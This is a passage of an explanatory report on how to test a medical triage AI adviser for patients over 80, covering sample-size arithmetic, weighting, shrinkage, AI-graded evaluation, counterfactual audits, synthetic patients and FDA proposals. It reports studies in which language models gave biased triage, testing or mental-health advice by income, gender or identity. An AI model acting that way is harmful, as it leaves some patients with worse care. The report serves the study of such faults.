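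The size of the drops in this section is therefore weak evidence about how the triage adviser would perform in new patients. A model trained on text from thousands of sources might cope better with a new hospital than one trained at a single site, as the intensive care results weakly suggest. But the adviser also takes in everything about how a message is written, so it can go wrong in more ways than an alarm with a fixed list of inputs.

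## How many cases from the group itself are needed?

Since results for other models reveal so little about the triage adviser, the company will probably need a targeted evaluation, with cases drawn at random from the over-80s in its log. The arithmetic is the same as for an opinion poll:

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the error rate, n is the number of cases, and 1.96 is the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval. If the adviser is wrong on 12% of the over-80s, 100 cases give a margin of error of about 6.4 percentage points, and 451 cases give 3. Halving the margin to 1.5 points takes four times as many cases, about 1,800. If three doctors each spend ten minutes on a case, 451 cases take about 225 hours in total.

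The size of the population barely affects how many cases are needed unless the population is small. If only 600 people in a country have a rare disease, and the claim covers just those 600, 258 cases are enough for the 3-point margin. If the claim also covers future patients, the small population does not reduce the number needed.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent. If 451 messages came from 150 people who each wrote about three times, the effective sample size would be smaller, because an adviser that misreads a patient once may well misread the same patient again. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, evaluated speech recognition on 4,282 recorded snippets from only 105 speakers, and the confidence intervals were much wider when they counted speakers instead of snippets.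 Running the same case through the adviser many times doesn't add patients either, though McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, recommend repeated runs because a language model can answer the same input differently each time.

The simple formula is unreliable when there are few errors. For 4 errors in 40 cases, it gives an interval from 0.7% to 19.3%, while the Wilson interval, which behaves better in small samples, runs from 4% to 23%. With no errors, the simple formula gives a margin of zero, which is wrong. Suppose the company tests 300 cases and the adviser never tells someone who needs an ambulance to stay at home. If the true rate of this error were 1%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a true rate of about 1% is still possible. In general, when no errors are seen, the upper limit on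 the true rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.

The number of relevant cases may also be smaller than the number of patients. If 30 of the 300 patients needed an ambulance, the adviser could still be missing up to about 10% of such patients. Published results can rest on even fewer cases. *Development of a stacking model for personalized treatment of Crohn’s disease* reports 100% accuracy in patients aged 40 and over, but there were only four, and its researchers warn against drawing conclusions. A model that is wrong half the time would have about a 6% chance of getting all four right.

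### Showing that the error rate is low enough

The company wants to claim an error rate of at most 10%, so the upper end of its interval has to fall below 10%. To have an 80% chance of showing this, it needs about 720 cases if the true rate is 7% and about 6,900 if the true rate is 9%. If the true rate is 12%, adding cases makes the test more likely to fail.

A buyer might care more about whether the adviser is as good as the nurses it replaces than about a fixed limit. No study can prove that two error rates are identical, so researchers choose a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest disadvantage they would accept. They then test whether the upper end of the confidence interval for the difference in error rates is below that margin. Suppose the nurses and the adviser are each wrong on 10% of the over-80s and the margin is 3 percentage points. With separate groups of patients, an 80%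 chance of showing non-inferiority takes about 1,570 patients in each group. If both advise on the same patients, and exactly one of them is wrong on 10% of those patients, about 870 patients in total are enough.

As with the 10% limit, the company should set the margin before the test. It should also compare each new version of the adviser with the nurses. If it instead compares each version with the previous one and allows 3 points each time, three updates could raise the error rate from 10% to 19%.

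"No significant difference" does not prove that a model works equally well for two groups, though it is often read that way. Suppose a model is wrong on 12 of 100 older patients and 63 of 900 younger ones. The 5-point difference is not statistically significant, but the confidence interval runs from 1.6 points better to 11.6 points worse for the older group. Herlihy and colleagues detected no variation between groups in the share of readmitted patients that a model had missed. They concluded that their samples were too small, not that the model performed equally well for everyone.

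### Models that give a probability

For a model that predicts a risk, the company has to measure discrimination and calibration. An old rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. A small test can be badly misleading. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated model, with 100 patients in each. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from 0 to about 30% across the tests.

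They replace the rule of thumb with a separate calculation for each measure, and the largest answer sets the sample size. Three of the formulas can be written as

observed/expected: n = (1 − φ)/(φ × SE²)

calibration slope: n = 1/(SE² × A × V)

c statistic: SE² = C(1 − C) × [1 + (n/2 − 1) × ((1 − C)/(2 − C) + C/(1 + C))] / (n²φ(1 − φ))

φ is the share of patients who have the outcome, C is the expected c statistic, and SE is the standard error the researchers will accept. The observed/expected ratio compares the number of outcomes with the number the model predicted, and its SE is on a log scale. The calibration slope is 1 when the predicted risks are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme. A is the average of p(1 − p) over patients, where p is now a patient's predicted risk. V is the variance of the log odds of p, with each patient counted in proportion to p(1 − p).

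Riley and colleagues work through the example of a model that predicts whether adults in hospital with COVID-19 will deteriorate. They expected 43% of patients to deteriorate and the model to have a c statistic of 0.77.

| Measure | Target width of the 95% interval | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| Observed/expected ratio | 0.22 | 423 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 |
| c statistic | 0.1 | 347 |
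| Net benefit (value for decisions) | 0.2 | 38 or 407, depending on the risk at which doctors act |

The test therefore needs 949 patients. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) reports 1,056 patients for the same model with slightly different inputs, and 1,181 after allowing for uncertainty about how well the model performs.

Testing a model in a narrowly defined group usually takes more patients. If everyone in a nursing home is at high risk, the predicted risks are close together and V is small. Halving V doubles the number of patients needed for the calibration slope to about 1,900. A rare outcome also raises the number needed. If only 5% of patients had the outcome, the number for the c statistic would be about 1,780 instead of 347.

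### Twenty groups at once

If buyers ask for separate results on twenty groups, at 451 cases each, the company needs about 9,000 cases and 4,500 hours of doctors' time. The total would be lower if some patients belonged to several groups, as an 88-year-old who speaks Somali might.

Testing many groups also makes it more likely that at least one will pass by luck. If the adviser's true error rate were exactly at the limit in all twenty groups, each group would have about a 2.5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passed would be about 40%. A company that tested twenty groups and advertised only the successes could easily make a false claim. A simple correction is to divide the allowed probability of error by twenty. With this correction, a 3-point margin requires about 1,070 cases per group, or more than 21,000 in all.

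A claim that the adviser works in all twenty groups needs no such correction, because every group must pass. But if each group has an 80% chance of passing, the chance that they all pass is about 1%. To raise that chance to 80% when every true error rate is 7%, the company would need about 1,500 cases per group instead of 720.

McKinney and colleagues recommend choosing the groups before the test, typically by age, sex, race and ethnicity. This prevents a company from searching the results for a group in which its model did well, but testing many groups still requires many expert labels. So statisticians have looked for ways to get the same precision from fewer labels.

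### Sampling the difficult cases more heavily

Doctors learn little from labelling a case that the adviser almost certainly got right. The company could label more of the doubtful ones, provided it knows each case's chance of selection and weights the results back:

estimated error rate = (1/N) × Σ Lᵢ/πᵢ

N is the number of over-80s in the log, Lᵢ is the loss on a labelled case, and πᵢ is the probability that the company selected that case. A case with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten cases.

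Suppose a second AI model disagrees with the adviser on 20% of the messages. The adviser is wrong on 45% of those and on 3.75% of the rest, so its overall error rate is 12%. The most precise estimate comes from sampling each part in proportion to its share of the messages times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the error rate in that part. Here, that is 107 cases from the messages where the models disagree and 163 from the others. These 270 cases give the same 3-point margin as 451 cases drawn at random.

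The gain from sampling flagged cases more heavily depends on how well the flag separates errors from correct answers. The company took half of its 500 cases from the 10% of contacts that the training-data audit had flagged. This made its estimate for those contacts more precise but raised the standard error for the whole group from 1.2 to 1.4 points.

Failing to weight cases to correct for unequal chances of selection can do more harm than using a small sample. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) used a set of chatbot conversations in which users had rated every response. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear, then analyzed them as if every response had been equally likely to be chosen. The bias remained as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained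 the true value much less than 95% of the time. A company that labels mostly the cases people complained about has the same problem, but can't correct it without knowing each case's chance of selection.

### Borrowing from other groups

Even a large test can contain very few patients of a particular kind. Herlihy and colleagues sampled 5,000 records of hospital patients with diabetes. These included 620 women aged 80 and over, but only six of them were Hispanic. When they divided the records by age, sex and race or ethnicity, nearly half of the 32 groups had fewer than 25 cases.

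Statisticians often handle such groups by combining the group's own result with a prediction based on the others. This is called shrinkage, because it pulls unusual results toward the prediction:

estimate = γ × (group's own rate) + (1 − γ) × (predicted rate), where γ = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

σ is the standard error of the group's own rate, and τ is how much groups typically differ from their predictions. Suppose the adviser is wrong on 8 of 40 patients over 80, or 20%, while results from other patients predict 11%. If σ is 5 points and τ is 3, then γ is about 0.26 and the estimate is 13.4%. With 400 cases and the same 20%, γ would be 0.78 and the estimate 18%. The group's own data count for more as they accumulate.

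Miller and Herlihy use different models to do the borrowing. Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, fit a statistical model to the risk scores of all patients at once, given their outcomes and characteristics, and calculate each group's AUC from the fitted model. Their method needs a score, which the triage adviser doesn't give. Herlihy and colleagues model the performance measure itself:

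group's rate = overall rate + age effect + sex effect + ethnicity effect + an effect for this group alone

The fitting procedure penalizes large effects, so each effect stays near zero unless the data clearly support a larger one. The method returns the group's own rate if there is no penalty and nearly the same rate for every group if the penalty is very large.

Both methods helped most in the smallest groups. Miller and colleagues checked theirs against results from 96,229 hospital admissions, using samples of 5,000. Their intervals were always narrower than those based on the group's data alone, and their estimates were often more accurate. But in simulations where the group characteristics interacted, using a model that was too simple gave worse results than using only the group's own data. Herlihy and colleagues found that Miller's intervals were too narrow. Their own were up to 20%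 narrower than the standard ones and contained the true value about as often as they should.

These methods also work for language models. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) estimates the accuracy of four small models by topic on many sets of questions, one of them medical. Shrinkage lowered the mean squared error by 30% on average compared with using only each topic's own questions, about the same improvement as 40% more cases would give. Kawano and colleagues had about 27 labels for each of 34 types of task. Their best method lowered the typical error from 8.2 to 5.9 points, about as much as doubling the labels would. Most of that gain came from other information, such as how often earlier models had answered the same questions correctly, and little came from simple pooling across tasks.

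Borrowing assumes that the group resembles the others, but the buyer wants a test because it may not. If the adviser's true error rate for the over-80s in the example is 20%, the interval around the shrunken estimate of 13.4% runs from about 8% to 18%, which excludes the true rate. Adding more patients of other ages won't fix this. Intervals that contain the true rate for 95% of groups on average can still exclude it for the one unusual group that the claim is about. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) describes a similar weakness in estimates of school test results, where a standard shrinkage method gave precise but overconfident estimates. The problem mattered most for groups with about two students per state.

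Borrowing is therefore a good way to scan many groups for possible problems, and it helps prevent overreaction to one extreme result. It is a weaker basis for a claim about a named group. If the company borrows, it should also report the group's own rate and γ, so that a buyer can see how much of the estimate comes from other patients.

### Letting an AI model grade most cases

The company could also ask another AI model to judge whether each piece of advice was right. AI grading is cheap enough to cover the whole log, but the grader makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses a small number of expert labels to measure those mistakes and correct for them:

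estimate = average AI grade on N cases + average of (expert grade − AI grade) on n cases

Suppose the AI grader marks the adviser's advice as wrong for 9% of 10,000 messages from people over 80. Doctors then grade the advice for a random sample of these messages. The grader missed an error in 4% of the sample and marked correct advice as wrong in 1%. The correction is 4 − 1 = 3 percentage points, which raises the estimated error rate from 9% to 12%.

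The variance of this estimate is roughly

(variance of expert grade − AI grade)/n + (variance of AI grade)/N

The second part is tiny when N is 10,000. In the example, the differences between the two grades have a variance of about 0.049, compared with 0.106 for the doctors' grades alone. The company therefore needs about 218 expert labels instead of 451 for a 3-point margin.

The savings disappear if the grader is poor. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences in 68% of comparisons between two chatbot answers. Judging triage is a different task, but if a grader agreed with the doctors only 68% of the time, the company would need more than twice as many labels as it would without a grader. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solves this by multiplying the AI grades by a number λ, which the method chooses from the data.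 If the grades are useless, λ is close to 0 and the estimate relies almost entirely on the experts.

Kawano and colleagues tested both versions by using earlier models' answers to predict whether a newer model would be right. With two weak predictors, the original method increased the typical error from 8.2 points to about 10.5, while the version with λ kept it at 8.0 to 8.2. With a strong predictor, both lowered it to 7.4. Combining this correction with borrowing gave the 5.9 points mentioned above.

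### Why the grader needs checking within the group

The basic method assumes that the expert-graded and AI-graded cases come from the same population. Suppose the company has doctors grade 1,000 messages from younger patients, finds that the AI grader's mistakes cancel out, and so applies no correction for the over-80s. The grader marks the adviser wrong on 7% of the older patients' messages, with a calculated margin of error of just over one percentage point. If the grader misses many of the adviser's errors in this group, the true rate could still be 12%.

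This could easily happen, because the grader and the adviser may be language models that learned from similar text. If neither recognizes sudden confusion as a possible sign of pneumonia, the adviser will recommend rest and the grader will approve. The two would then agree most where the adviser is most dangerous. The company can estimate λ from patients of all ages, but it has to estimate the correction from people over 80, so all 218 expert labels in the example have to come from this group.

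How often the experts agree with each other also matters. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examined AI graders of summaries of computer code, and found that when human raters disagreed, checking the AI graders against pooled human labels often made them seem to match or surpass people. Doctors may well disagree more about an 88-year-old with five illnesses than about a healthy 30-year-old. The company should have at least two doctors grade each case separately, and report how often they agree in each age group before it compares the AI grader with their joint verdict.

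### Checking the reweighted estimate

The 40 tested patients over 80 allowed only a rough check of conditional exchangeability. The company can check it better by collecting a targeted sample and comparing the observed error rate with the 12% it predicted by reweighting.

Even this test has little power. If the true rate is 16.4%, as in the example where conditional shift added 4.4 points, the company has only about a 19% chance of finding a statistically significant difference with 100 targeted cases, and about a 42% chance with 451. Even with unlimited targeted cases, the chance would be only about 70%, because the prediction has its own 3.5-point margin of error. The company could make the prediction more precise by labelling more younger patients with several illnesses, but labelling more over-80s would be a better use of the doctors' time.

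The company should therefore report the interval for the difference, not just whether the test found a difference. If 13 of the 100 targeted cases are wrong, the difference is 1 point, with an interval from about −6.5 to 8.5 points. That interval is compatible with perfect exchangeability, but also with odds of error nearly twice as high as predicted. In the sensitivity analysis, multiplying the odds by 1.3 was enough to defeat the claim that the error rate is at most 15%.

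Combining the two estimates can give a wrong answer even when they seem to agree. Weighting each by its precision would put about 80% of the weight on the reweighted prediction. If the true rate is 16.4%, the combined estimate would average about 12.8%, with a margin of about 3 points, and that range would usually not include the true rate. The company would still pass the test of agreement about four times in five, so the test would usually not prevent this mistake.

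The comparison is more useful for showing how well reweighting works for this adviser. If the company makes the same comparison in ten groups and the predictions are close each time, it has some reason to trust reweighting in an eleventh group where it can't find enough patients. That reason is weaker if the eleventh group is pregnant women or people with a rare disease, who may differ from the tested patients in ways that the other ten groups did not.

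## Does changing the patient described in a prompt show how a model performs for that group?

When real cases from a group are scarce, a company can create more by editing the cases it has. The triage company could take its 1,000 labelled cases, change every patient's age to 85, run the adviser again and count how often the advice changes. Researchers call this a counterfactual test, and the share of cases in which the advice changes is the flip rate. Many audits of medical language models use this method, usually changing race, sex or income instead of age.

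The flip rate measures how often an adviser's advice changes when the patient's description changes, not how often the advice is wrong. Suppose the company changes the age in 100 cases, and doctors decide that the right advice changes in 10 of them. For example, a blow to the head with a brief blackout may need a hospital scan at 85 but not at 45. Suppose also that two advisers were each wrong on 5 of the original cases, none of them among these 10. The first ignores age, so its flip rate is 0%, but it is now wrong on 15 cases. The second correctly changes its advice in those 10 cases and no others, so its flip rate is 10% and it is still wrong on 5. An auditor who treats every flip as a fault would choose the first adviser, even though it makes more errors.

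Changing the age in a prompt to 85 doesn't reproduce the patients over 80 in the company's claim. The patients it tested have fewer long-term illnesses than the over-80s, and editing their age doesn't add any. If age itself had no effect, the adviser would be wrong on 7% of the edited cases and 12% of the real ones. Real patients over 80 may also describe symptoms differently, have longer records and get different care. The company can't count errors on the edited cases until doctors label them again, because the right answer may have changed.

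Some edits produce patients who make no sense. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added a race and sex to 150 exam questions and found that six models changed their answers in 20.3% of comparisons. But when a question didn't open with an age, their program described the patient as 45, even if the case was about a newborn. An edited label can also conflict with the rest of the text. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, point out that language models can infer a patient's race from notes that never state it.

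### Two well-known audits

In the largest audit, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds and the same clinical details, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*. The models made more than 1.7 million recommendations on triage, tests, treatment and mental-health assessment. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and no further testing more often for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models also recommended mental-health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as for other groups.

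These results are good evidence of a fault, since a patient's income doesn't change which scan the symptoms call for, but they don't give the models' error rate for any of these groups. For example, the models also sent cases labelled as homeless to urgent care more often. That is hard to justify when the clinical details are identical, but real homeless patients may be sicker than their records show, so some of the extra caution might be right for them.

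A counterfactual test can show which of a model's decisions change with the patient described. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* applied such a test to OpenEvidence, a literature-based medical tool that tens of thousands of American doctors use daily. The tool's advice on triage, tests and treatment was consistent across 20 patient labels, but its advice on mental-health screening differed sharply.

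In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge the answers instead of only counting changes. Their collection, EquityMedQA, has 4,619 examples in seven datasets designed to provoke biased answers. Doctors, health-equity experts and members of the public gave 17,099 ratings, mainly of answers from Med-PaLM 2, an older Google model. The equity experts reported bias in 12.6% of answers to EquityMedQA questions and 3.0% of answers to a set of ordinary health questions. The 12.6% figure isn't an error rate for any group of patients, because the researchers chose questions likely to make a model fail.

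Two of the datasets consist of paired questions that differ in the patient's identity or circumstances. Raters judged whether the ideal answers to the two questions were the same. When they were, raters reported more bias if the model's answers differed. When the ideal answers differed, the similarity of the model's answers had no clear relationship to how much bias they reported. A change in the model's answer was therefore informative only when someone had judged that the answer should stay the same. Raters can also miss bias. When Med-PaLM 2 repeated a false belief about skin thickness in Black and White patients, only one of five doctors and one of five equity experts reported bias.

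### How often answers change for no medical reason

When a prompt is edited to describe a different patient, a model may change its answer only because the wording changed. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 exam cases, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1%.

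They then repeated an earlier test of how models react to a patient's gender and writing style, comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changed about as many words. Only 5 of 120 statistical tests were significant, and all 5 were for the smaller of the two models reacting to dramatic language, such as "really" and exclamation marks. The method can detect a strong effect. When the models were asked whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed the answers in 87% of cases for one model and 96% for the other. But the test used 100 cases and two older models, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

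Models can also give different answers to identical prompts. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran an AI agent ten times on each of 16 invented cases, which it had to triage, order tests for and treat. Two runs of the same case led to different actions in 8.7% of comparisons. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. They call this rate the instability floor and show how it relates to the flip rate. If the adviser sends a patient to the emergency department with probability p₀ in the original version of a case and p₁ in the edited version, then

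expected flip rate = p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀) = average floor + (p₁ − p₀)²

where the floor for each version is 2p(1 − p). Suppose changing the age from 45 to 85 raises the probability from 30% to 40%. The floors are 42% and 48%, which average 45%, and the expected flip rate is 46%. A ten-point change in the advice adds only one point to the flip rate, so a company that compared 46% with 45% might conclude that age hardly matters.

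Counting the flips in each direction shows the effect much more clearly. In 1,000 such pairs, the adviser would send only the older version of the patient to the emergency department about 280 times and only the younger version about 180 times.

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) measured how often changing a patient's gender and first name changed a model's triage level (the flip rate), and whether the changes favored one gender. The study tested five models on 9,346 pairs of cases made from a Boston hospital's emergency records. Flip rates ranged from 9.9% to 43.8%. Nemotron-3-Super had the highest rate but only a slight tendency to favor one gender. DeepSeek-V3.1 under-triaged the female version of a case about 2.15 times as often as the male version.

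Yet when Young and Matthews compared DeepSeek-V3.1's triage levels with actual hospital admissions, the calibration gap between women and men was only 0.013. The levels were about equally well calibrated for real women and men, even though the model treated two versions of the same patient differently.

Removing the patient's name, age and gender lowered the flip rate of another model, Gemini-3-Flash, from 11.7% to 0.5%. The triage company could get an excellent score the same way by hiding the patient's age from its adviser, but the adviser would then be less able to give an 85-year-old different advice when she needs it.

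Young and Matthews left obstetric cases out of their test because changing the patient's gender in them makes no sense. A gender swap therefore provides no evidence about pregnant women, one of the groups for which a company is most likely to lack real cases.

### How much weight should a detail have?

Some details about a patient should affect a model's advice, so an auditor needs to know how much they should. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, built a test in which they knew how much each detail should count. Each prompt described two simulated patients using numbers with clinical names, and the model chose which patient should have priority. Some of these fields always helped predict a patient's true risk. Others, called proxies, tended to differ between two hidden groups, much as neighborhood or insurance can differ by race. Wu and Xiao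 controlled how much the proxies helped predict risk, and could make them no help at all.

They then replaced one patient's proxy values with the values that patient would have had in the other group, and left everything else unchanged. Reliance is the resulting change in how often the model chose that patient, averaged over 99 pairs that they showed in both orders:

reliance = Pr(choose patient | values for group 1) − Pr(choose patient | values for group 0)

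The language models were compared with a simple statistical model, a Bayesian linear regression, fitted to the same eighty labelled examples included in their prompts. How much the regression relies on a patient characteristic shows roughly how much weight the examples justify giving it.

When the proxies carried no information, the regression's reliance on them was zero, while the language models' reliance was between 21 and 29 percentage points. The language models may have treated a higher number as a sign of greater need. To test this, Wu and Xiao divided each proxy into four categories and labeled them either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes.

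| Reliance on uninformative proxies, in points | Numbers | Ordered levels | Arbitrary codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 8.6 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 10.1 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 25 | 26.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29 | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| Regression on the same examples | 0 | −5.1 | −5.1 |

All four models relied more on the ordered levels than on the codes, although both carried the same information. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash the difference could be due to chance.

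Wu and Xiao then made the proxies more predictive in steps, and the regression's reliance on them rose from 0 to 23 points. For each point that it rose, the average reliance of Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen rose by only 0.05 points. When Wu and Xiao repeated the test of GPT-5.6 Terra, its reliance rose a little more, by 0.28 points per point, but with a wide margin of error.

Without a reference, a test that reports only how much a model's choices change cannot distinguish mistaken reliance on proxies from appropriate reliance. DeepSeek's reliance was 24 points when the proxies were useless, so almost all of it was a mistake. Its reliance was 21 points when the regression's was 23, which is about right.

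Accuracy did not reveal these errors either. In one setup, reliance differed by 16.7 points between models whose accuracy differed by only about two points. In another, two sets of examples led to similar error rates, 27.3% and 25.8%, but reliance was +10.1 points with one set and −8.1 with the other. Accuracy rose as the proxies became more predictive, but for Qwen, 12 of the 15 points of improvement came from scoring its old choices against the new right answers, not from learning.

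Wu and Xiao also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real records of patients with diabetes, asking it which of two discharged patients to call first. Replacing the patient's insurer and source of admission with values typical of another racial group moved the average choice by only 0.2 points. But in a version where Medicaid did predict risk, changing the insurer from Blue Cross/Blue Shield to Medicaid moved it by 40.3 points, when the rule justified 10.4. A model can therefore react strongly to one label even when the average change is small.

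These experiments used tables of numbers, and the proxies never explained more than about a third of the differences in risk. The triage adviser reads messages, and the right advice often depends heavily on age. To find out whether the adviser gives age the right weight, the company would need labelled cases from both older and younger people. But once it has labelled cases from people over 80, it can count the adviser's errors on them, and a reliance audit would be useful mainly for explaining those errors.

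### Patients written by a language model

The company could ask a language model to write messages from imaginary 88-year-olds instead of editing real cases. A geriatrician might find each message believable even if the mix of patients is unrealistic. Ahsan and colleagues cite a finding that 97% of the rheumatoid arthritis patients GPT-4 invented were women, compared with about 66% of real patients.

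Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, studied this problem in mental health. Four inexpensive models filled in questionnaires as patients from 120 demographic groups. Each model did this 30 times per group for each of two ways of describing the patient, giving 28,800 responses in total. Keough compared their scores on a depression questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 24, with those from a large US health survey.

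The simulated patients were plausible individually but far too depressed as a population. Among those with raised scores, 97.3% met a formal diagnostic rule about which symptoms must be present. However, the average score was 2.8 to 5.5 points too high in every group that Keough could check, and 18.2% of the simulated patients reached the threshold for treatment, compared with 7.5% of American adults. The gaps were smaller but still present when compared with more recent survey data, which show more depression.

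A single correction for all patients would not fix the error, because it was larger for low-income patients than for high-income ones. Two of the models shrank the real difference between Black and White people's scores, and the other two removed or reversed it. Keough varied race, gender identity, income and relationship status but not age, so the size of these errors can't be applied to patients over 80.

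The wrong mix of invented patients could make the triage adviser look much safer than it is. In the pneumonia example, its error rate was about 21% if 30% of patients over 80 mentioned only confusion and tiredness. If only 10% of the invented patients do, the measured error rate will be about 12%, even if every message is realistic.

### The person at the keyboard

Edited and invented cases also leave out the person who uses the product. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, people using the models did far worse than the models did alone. Each participant received one of ten scenarios (heise online, *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*), including a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly out of breath (University of Oxford, 2026). Participants who asked a chatbot made no better decisions than those who used other methods, such as an ordinary internet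 search (Reuters, *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods*, 2026).

If the researchers had changed the young man's age to 85 and run the models alone, they could have learned whether the models' score changed, but not how well an 85-year-old would do with the chatbot. That depends on what he mentions, whether he answers its questions, and whether he follows its advice. To find that out, the company would have to recruit people over 80, and relatives who write for them, to use the adviser.

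Small differences in how patients write can also change a model's advice. MIT News describes a test in which researchers altered patients' messages in nine ways, such as adding typos or dramatic language. Four models became 7 to 9 percent more likely to suggest that patients look after themselves. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that some effects of this kind are a general reaction to rewording. But if people over 80 tend to write in a way that makes the advice worse, the model will make more errors for them even if it doesn't react to their age.

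### What a counterfactual test can add

A counterfactual test can prove that a model makes errors without anyone labelling a case. If only one level of urgency is right, and it is the same for both versions of a case, a model that gives two different answers must be wrong at least once. Its average error rate over the two versions is therefore at least half the flip rate. If gender should make no difference in Young and Matthews' cases, the flip rate of 43.8% means Nemotron-3-Super was wrong at least 21.9% of the time.

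This reasoning gives a minimum error rate but no maximum, because an adviser with a flip rate of zero might be wrong on both versions of every case. The minimum also applies only to the cases in the test, which may be very different from the messages that people over 80 send.

Counterfactual tests can still help the company decide what to measure in real patients. Suppose it rewrites 500 messages from nurses as if a patient's daughter had written them, keeping the medical facts the same, and the advice changes in 15% of cases. If paraphrasing the messages in the nurses' own style changes the advice in only 6%, the company has good reason to record who writes each message and to include enough messages from relatives in its targeted evaluation. It can rerun the test with little effort whenever it updates the adviser, and reserve the doctors' time for labelling real cases from people over 80.

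## What must developers show before release, and what is left to each hospital?

Labelling hundreds of cases from people over 80 costs money, and the triage company may do only as much testing as a regulator or a buyer demands. In the United States, the regulator is the FDA, whose main document on products like the adviser is a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 18, 2026). It is neither guidance nor draft guidance, and the agency wrote that the paper changes no policy and sets no expectations for the evidence in future applications.

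FDA guidance on generative AI devices could take years. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the key guidance came years later. In the meantime, companies looked at the devices the FDA had already authorized to work out what it would accept. Covington also notes that the FDA does not say which generative AI functions count as medical devices. An AI adviser that tells patients whether to go to the emergency department probably counts as one.

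### What the FDA is considering

The agency would require more evidence for riskier products, judging risk by how independently a product acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, lists some of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while telling someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department is high risk. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make such advice less directive, and sending everyone to the emergency department also counts as a harm. The triage adviser would therefore face some of the heavier evidence requirements.

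The company would have to test the finished product, not the language model underneath it, in two stages. The first is benchmarking, or running the product through large sets of test cases outside clinical care. The FDA proposes ten elements, and a company would choose the ones that fit its product.

| Area | What the benchmarks would test |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies; staying within the product's purpose; admitting uncertainty |
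| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge; gathering information; calculations such as doses; communication |
| Generalizability | Consistency when the same case is repeated or reworded; performance in subgroups |
| Agents | Planning and using tools safely |

The subgroup element covers demographics, dialects, accents and levels of literacy, so it would include people over 80. It is weak because it falls in the first stage, where a company could use edited or invented patients instead of real ones. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the FDA asks how companies should account for differences between synthetic and real data.

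The agency also sees problems with public benchmarks. Test questions may have leaked into the training data, leading models may all score near the top, and the cases may not represent real patients. Dr. Badano, who leads a team at the FDA's device center, warned the agency's advisers in 2024 that benchmarks risk overfitting to particular data, according to the FDA minutes. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) lists the same faults.

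Random sampling can still measure how well generative AI performs on average, because the margin of error depends on how many cases doctors label, not on how varied the messages are. A random 451 messages from the over-80s in the log give a 3-point margin whether patients can write a thousand kinds of message or a billion. Companies have usually tested software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but according to a passage that Eglovitch quotes, the range of both for generative AI "may be too large for such testing to be practical". That is true if the aim is to cover every kind of message.

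Random sampling can easily miss a rare but dangerous reply, and a product that nobody has used yet has no log to sample from.

### Clinical confirmation

The second stage would deal partly with that last problem. The FDA calls it clinical confirmation and describes five methods, in rising order of rigor:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the company runs the product on messages that real patients sent in the past.
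2. In a shadow deployment, the product runs in a live service, but neither patients nor staff see its output.
3. Trained actors play patients and talk to the product.
4. Clinicians judge the product's output on real cases.
5. The company runs a prospective study, which may be a randomized trial.

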